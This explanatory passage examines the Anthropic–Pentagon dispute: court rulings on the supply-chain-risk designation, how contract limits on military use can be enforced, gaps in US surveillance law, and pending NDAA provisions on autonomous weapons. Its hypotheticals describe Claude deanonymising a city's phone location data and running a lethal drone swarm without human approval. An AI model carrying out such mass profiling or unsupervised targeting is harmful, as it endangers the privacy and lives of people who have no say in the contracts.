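Right after the August ruling, the Pentagon repeated its position that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal.

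Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, insisted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. He had said the same after Lin's preliminary injunction in March, according to *‘Premature’: Anthropic still in trouble despite court win, lawyers and lobbyists say* (2026). Both times he relied on the Section 4713 exclusion.

These responses did not address most of what Lin had found unlawful. She had held that officials punished a critic, skipped required steps and announced a boycott that the government's own lawyers could not defend. Her ruling did not establish that a company may restrict military operations. Because a second statute kept Claude out of military work, the administration could leave her findings largely unanswered in public. An appeal would matter more for the president's government-wide order, which has no second statute to support it.

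### How much is the ruling worth?

Some lawyers doubted the practical value of Anthropic's victory, mainly because the government can lawfully buy from someone else and can use another statute.

Lee and colleagues wrote that the ruling does not "hand Anthropic a customer." They based this on the separate order in which Lin set out the relief. Paragraph 14 of that order leaves the Department free to decline Anthropic's products or move to another provider by lawful means, and they expected the government to rely on that paragraph.

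Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who later compared the OpenAI and Google contracts, made the second point as early as March. He called much of the public celebration of the preliminary injunction "premature" and thought the D.C. Circuit would probably rule differently from Lin. According to the article that quoted him, Katsas and Rao had both taken a broad view of the government's national security powers. On August 28, MLex, a regulatory news service, likewise called the dispute "far from resolved".

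Bullock's prediction was right, but it concerned only one of the two cases. Lee and colleagues, writing before the September ruling, partly answered the pessimists. Under their distinction, an ordinary purchasing preference survives, but a restriction that extended to Anthropic's business unrelated to the government does not.

The second kind of restriction could have cost Anthropic far more than its military contract, which was worth at most $200 million. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against that figure. Some of that loss would still occur under the Department's Section 4713 exclusion, so the estimate overstates the loss Lin's order prevented. But her order also describes a partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year and replaced Claude with a competitor's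 model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The Section 4713 exclusion does not cover such work.

Lin also made her ruling fairly easy to enforce. According to Lee and colleagues, she told agencies to withdraw their instructions and kept authority over the case to make sure they complied. If an agency quietly kept following the president's order, Anthropic could go back to her instead of filing a new lawsuit.

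The ruling is stronger than one common description of it suggests. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms falls outside the definition in Section 3252, so the Department could not fix its designation with better paperwork about the same conduct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this holding in their account of her decision, but they wrote in their summary that the designation "failed on the record rather than on the law", which implies that the Department could try again with a longer memo and a proper risk assessment.

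Open Magazine said the Washington case could affect Anthropic's access to civilian government contracts, and Lee and colleagues described Section 4713 as applying to the whole federal procurement system. Civilian agencies can use the statute, but the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed covers only the Department of War.

### How the assessments changed after September 25

At the end of August, the government was promising to appeal, but on September 25, Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was weighing its options. Legal commentary also turned to a different account of why the government had acted. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, covered the ruling that day in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The headline, which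 ends with the words "Not Its Speech", states the majority's holding on motive, which is nearly the opposite of what Lin had found a month earlier.

Advice to contractors became more cautious. On September 3, Lee and colleagues told contractors to check both designations before certifying anything to the government, and to answer separately for each contract. Lee and colleagues noted that contracting offices had been sending certification requests that varied in wording and scope. About a month later, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360 that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

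The September ruling made the exclusion, in force since March, much less likely to end soon, though it did not widen it. A contractor willing to keep separate systems for a few months might not want to do so for years. The harsher advice is therefore reasonable as business planning, even though civilian use of Claude remains legal.

Views about speech shifted in a similar way. Lee and colleagues had stressed that public advocacy stays protected during a contract dispute. After September 25, Law360 reported that the broad reading of Section 4713 might make contractors more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Department. These views are compatible, because a contractor may have the right to speak and still struggle to prove that it lost the work for speaking.

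Since then, legal commentators have mostly argued about the September ruling. Kevin Frazier criticized the majority's reading of the 2018 law in Lawfare, and on November 20 Morse predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case. If it does and adopts Judge Henderson's reading, an open refusal will not count as a supply chain risk under either statute. Developers would then have something close to the right that Open Magazine described in August, though it would come from statutory wording rather than the First Amendment.

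## Do contract limits on surveillance and weapons work, or is legislation needed?

A contract limit on military use works mainly when the military chooses to respect it. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, so a breach would probably have left the company with just a claim for money, and only if it discovered the breach. A statute could cover every developer's models and bind later secretaries of war. But the main bill on military AI in 2026 would still allow lethal autonomous weapons, and it addresses surveillance less fully than rival proposals do.

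### What Anthropic could do about a breach

If the Department had used Claude Gov to sort through millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from a leak, a contractor or a news report, and most of the evidence would have been classified.

A company can sue the federal government for breach of contract, usually in the Court of Federal Claims. That court awards money and generally cannot order an agency to stop what it is doing. The company might also argue that using software outside the terms of its license infringes copyright, but Congress has limited the remedy for infringement by the government to money too.

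Any damages could be small. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* (2021), an appeals court held the Navy liable for copying a company's program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the usage tracking the company had required. The company eventually won $154,400, based largely on an estimate of how many people had used the program. Anthropic's loss would be even harder to calculate, because a forbidden use of a model the Department has already paid for costs the company little revenue. The Americans under surveillance would suffer most, and they are not parties to the contract.

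Secrecy could also end the case early. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when military secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract claim, the court may have to leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit.

Anthropic could still end the relationship and withhold its next model, but it could not take back the one already delivered. Government policy has also discouraged developers from trying since June 5, 2026, when the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the memo means that a company cannot pull a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns. This changes little for Claude Gov,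 but it matters to a developer such as OpenAI, which runs its own safety software while the military uses its models.

The limits still had some value. The Department spent months trying to remove them, which it had little reason to do if it planned to ignore them. Government lawyers read contracts, and a written limit gives an official a reason to object to an order to cross it. That protection depends on the good faith of people inside the Department. IHRB, a human rights organization, praised the company's stand, but its *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026) noted continuing doubt about whether such clauses would hold in practice.

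Independent inspection would help because someone other than the user would check compliance. A contract could let someone with a security clearance, such as the Department's inspector general, review the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and report violations to Congress. This would still not reveal any secrets to the developer.

### When the model arrives through another contractor

Anthropic's partners, not the Department, agreed to the usage policy for Claude Gov. Even Michael's memo, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", the company that deals directly with the Department. A supplier further down the chain usually cannot sue the government for breach because it has no contract with the government. Anthropic would have to pursue a claim against its partner,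 which might not have known about the forbidden use either.

If a partner agrees to an "any lawful use" clause with the Department, but its license from Anthropic forbids two lawful uses of the model, it has promised rights it does not have. If the Department then asks for a forbidden use, the partner must break one of the two contracts. Most contractors would rather avoid this problem by choosing a different model.

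Contractors also use Claude to make products that they sell to the military but that do not contain Claude. For example, a company might use the commercial version of Claude to write targeting software for a drone. Anthropic could close the company's account if it found out, but the drone's software would still work because it does not depend on Claude.

A limit on Claude also doesn't restrict any other model. Eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" by May, so the Department can take a task Anthropic forbids to one of them, unless that company's own terms rule it out. The law therefore matters more than any single developer's limits.

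### What "lawful" permits in weapons

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

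The directive does not define that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in the LawAI analysis *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. Under this reading, a person could assess the area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates on its own.

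Suppose a commander knows enemy tanks are crossing a desert area with no civilians. She sends a swarm of drones to patrol the area for two hours and attack any tank they recognize, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The laws of war still apply, but they are relatively easy to satisfy with no civilians nearby. If senior officials had approved the weapon, her decision about where, when and what to attack could count as appropriate human judgment. Anthropic's limit would forbid Claude to run the swarm, because the software would be choosing and attacking targets with no human in the loop.

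Michael Dorf doubted that such cases are common. In Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, he argued that today's autonomous weapons would do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law, so a contract for "any lawful purpose" would arguably already exclude them. He concluded that Anthropic wanted explicit limits because it rightly did not trust the Department to interpret the law correctly. His argument is strong for weapons used in a city but much weaker for those used in an empty desert, where the law may well allow what an explicit limit forbids.

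Some cases are hard to classify. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks a specific group that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones would become an autonomous weapon if they then hunted the tanks one by one. A contract that forbids "autonomous" weapons has the same uncertain boundary unless it defines the term more precisely than the Pentagon does.

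Just Security wrote in July that there was no public report of the United States fielding an offensive weapon of this kind. But the safeguards are easier to change than a law. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews for an urgent military need, and the secretary can rewrite the directive. NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by early September. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to him about the dangers of a rapid revision and asked how the Department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update.

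### What "lawful" permits in surveillance

The gaps in surveillance law are wider. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, described them to the D.C. Circuit in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with a brief supporting Anthropic. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell them. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and trace where else one of them has been.

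The Stored Communications Act of 1986 usually requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand customers' records from a phone or internet company. The Act does not cover purchases from data brokers. The Department also says its purchases fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main law on spying inside the United States.

The Constitution may fill part of the gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a phone company. The Court worried that the government could cheaply reconstruct a person's movements, and buying the same information raises a similar worry. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases.

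Now suppose the agency is looking for people secretly working for a foreign government. It buys a month of location data for every phone in an American city. The data has no names attached, so Claude identifies each phone's owner from where the phone spends the night and the working day. Claude then adds web browsing records and social media posts, and picks out residents whose movements resemble those of a known agent. Each purchase is arguably lawful, and the agency could say the search serves its counterintelligence mission. Anthropic's limit would forbid the search because finding a few suspects this way means building a profile of everyone in the city.

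The government also holds a great deal of data it did not buy. Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies monitor nearly 300,000 targets and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages from Americans in contact with those targets. Analysts can then search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant, according to the ACLU and CDT.

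Anthropic's limit may not cover such searches. ACLU and CDT, which supported Anthropic, acknowledge in a footnote that, according to The New York Times, the company had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under FISA. The groups thought this raised important questions about what Anthropic means by mass surveillance. If Anthropic and the government ever disputed a breach, much would depend on how "mass" was interpreted.

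Officials can also interpret the law in secret. A statute passed after the September 11 attacks let the government demand business records "relevant" to certain investigations. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency relied on that word to collect records of almost every phone call in the country. The public learned of this interpretation only when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents in 2013. People who suspect that the government is watching them can rarely challenge the surveillance, because they usually cannot prove it is happening.

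The ACLU and CDT want stricter surveillance laws, so they have a reason to emphasize the gaps, but their account of the purchases relies heavily on the government's own memos and letters. It supports Amodei's argument that a promise to follow the law does not rule out mass surveillance. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, so it does not restrict surveillance that is authorized and arguably lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

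### Who should set the limits?

One argument for leaving limits to the elected government is that nobody elected Amodei. A future chief executive could abandon his limits or add others, and a unit that used models from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic could end up with three sets of rules. Even IHRB agreed that strategic decisions about war belong to governments, and said that a company's ethics should not depend on its chief executive's convictions.

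Developers can reply that refusing to sell something is not the same as governing. The Department found other suppliers within months, so Anthropic's refusal did not decide what the military could do. The Department's claim to democratic authority is also weakest for secret surveillance, because voters have little control over programs that officials hide and justify with secret legal opinions.

A developer's best argument for setting limits is that it knows where its models fail. The government is still developing that knowledge. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, required the Department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and that the Department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have replaced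 today's models by then. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful model that a small targeting team uses.

But a developer's technical knowledge justifies warning the military about a model's errors more clearly than it justifies forbidding a use. The developer can publish the model's error rates and let the military decide whether to accept the risk. The argument from technical knowledge also applies mainly to weapons. How much the government should know about its citizens is a political question, and knowing how to train language models gives developers no special authority to answer it.

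Even for weapons, the argument may not always apply. Dorf asks what should happen if autonomous weapons eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Using them might then be morally required. Amodei's position is consistent with this, since he objected to the unreliability of today's systems, not to autonomous weapons in principle. A developer that limits a use because its model is unreliable should therefore say what test results would make it lift the limit.

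Congress can make a rule that covers every supplier and outlasts the people who negotiated it, which neither the Department nor a developer can do alone. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department was for two years, and the president gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the weapons directive. But AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a detailed statute could soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. That would keep the rules current but give up much of the permanence that makes a statute attractive.

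The phone records program is a more troubling objection, because the government relied on a statute to collect almost everyone's records. A new law would need precise definitions and someone outside the executive branch to check compliance. Congress still has the best claim to set limits on surveillance, since the people affected have no say in the contracts. A developer's limits are a reasonable stopgap until Congress acts.

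### What Congress considered in 2026

Most of the legislative activity has been in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Its rules on AI and autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

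| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for 2026, section 1061 | The Department must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and explain why | Law |
| House NDAA for 2027 (H.R. 8800) | The committee version gives the Department a year to update its policy and requires procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for autonomous weapons | The House passed the bill on July 22 |
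| Senate committee's NDAA for 2027 (S. 4784) | Writes "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, requires ways to supervise and stop a weapon, and bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Approved in committee; a vote to bring it to the Senate floor failed |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Bars the use of AI to target nuclear weapons | Introduced on June 2; no sign that it has passed |

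The House passed its bill 216 to 212, but the Senate failed to take up its own version on a vote of 50 to 46, according to a September report by POGO (2026), a government watchdog group. The two chambers still had to negotiate a common text. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's. There was no sign of an enacted version in early December, and the weapons provisions could still change or disappear.

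The Senate text would make the Pentagon's rules much harder to rewrite. It would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and it would create a database of failures and near misses. But a weapon that a person can stop may still choose and attack targets without anyone approving them, so the desert swarm would probably be legal if an operator could monitor it and call it off. The committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would check whether these weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

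On domestic surveillance, the Senate text is less specific than other Democratic proposals. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. None appears to have become law on its own, though the committee used substantial parts of the Kelly and Subramanyam bill. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that addressed AI surveillance among other risks, but only surveillance activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". If the Defense Intelligence Agency is right that neither applies to data it buys, the amendment would not cover surveillance using that data, which is the main gap.

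Retaliation against suppliers has received less attention. The provisions that Arms Control Association and Basumallik and colleagues describe regulate the Department's weapons, testing and purchasing, but not how it treats a company that rejects a contract term. Congress could protect such companies with a short amendment to Section 4713 stating that a restriction the supplier has openly disclosed is not manipulation. This would override the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute, but the Department could still buy a model without the restriction from another supplier.

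A law against the use itself would reach further, because it would apply whichever company supplied the model. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, every "any lawful use" clause would exclude it. If that ban had already existed, Anthropic would have had much less reason to refuse the clause.
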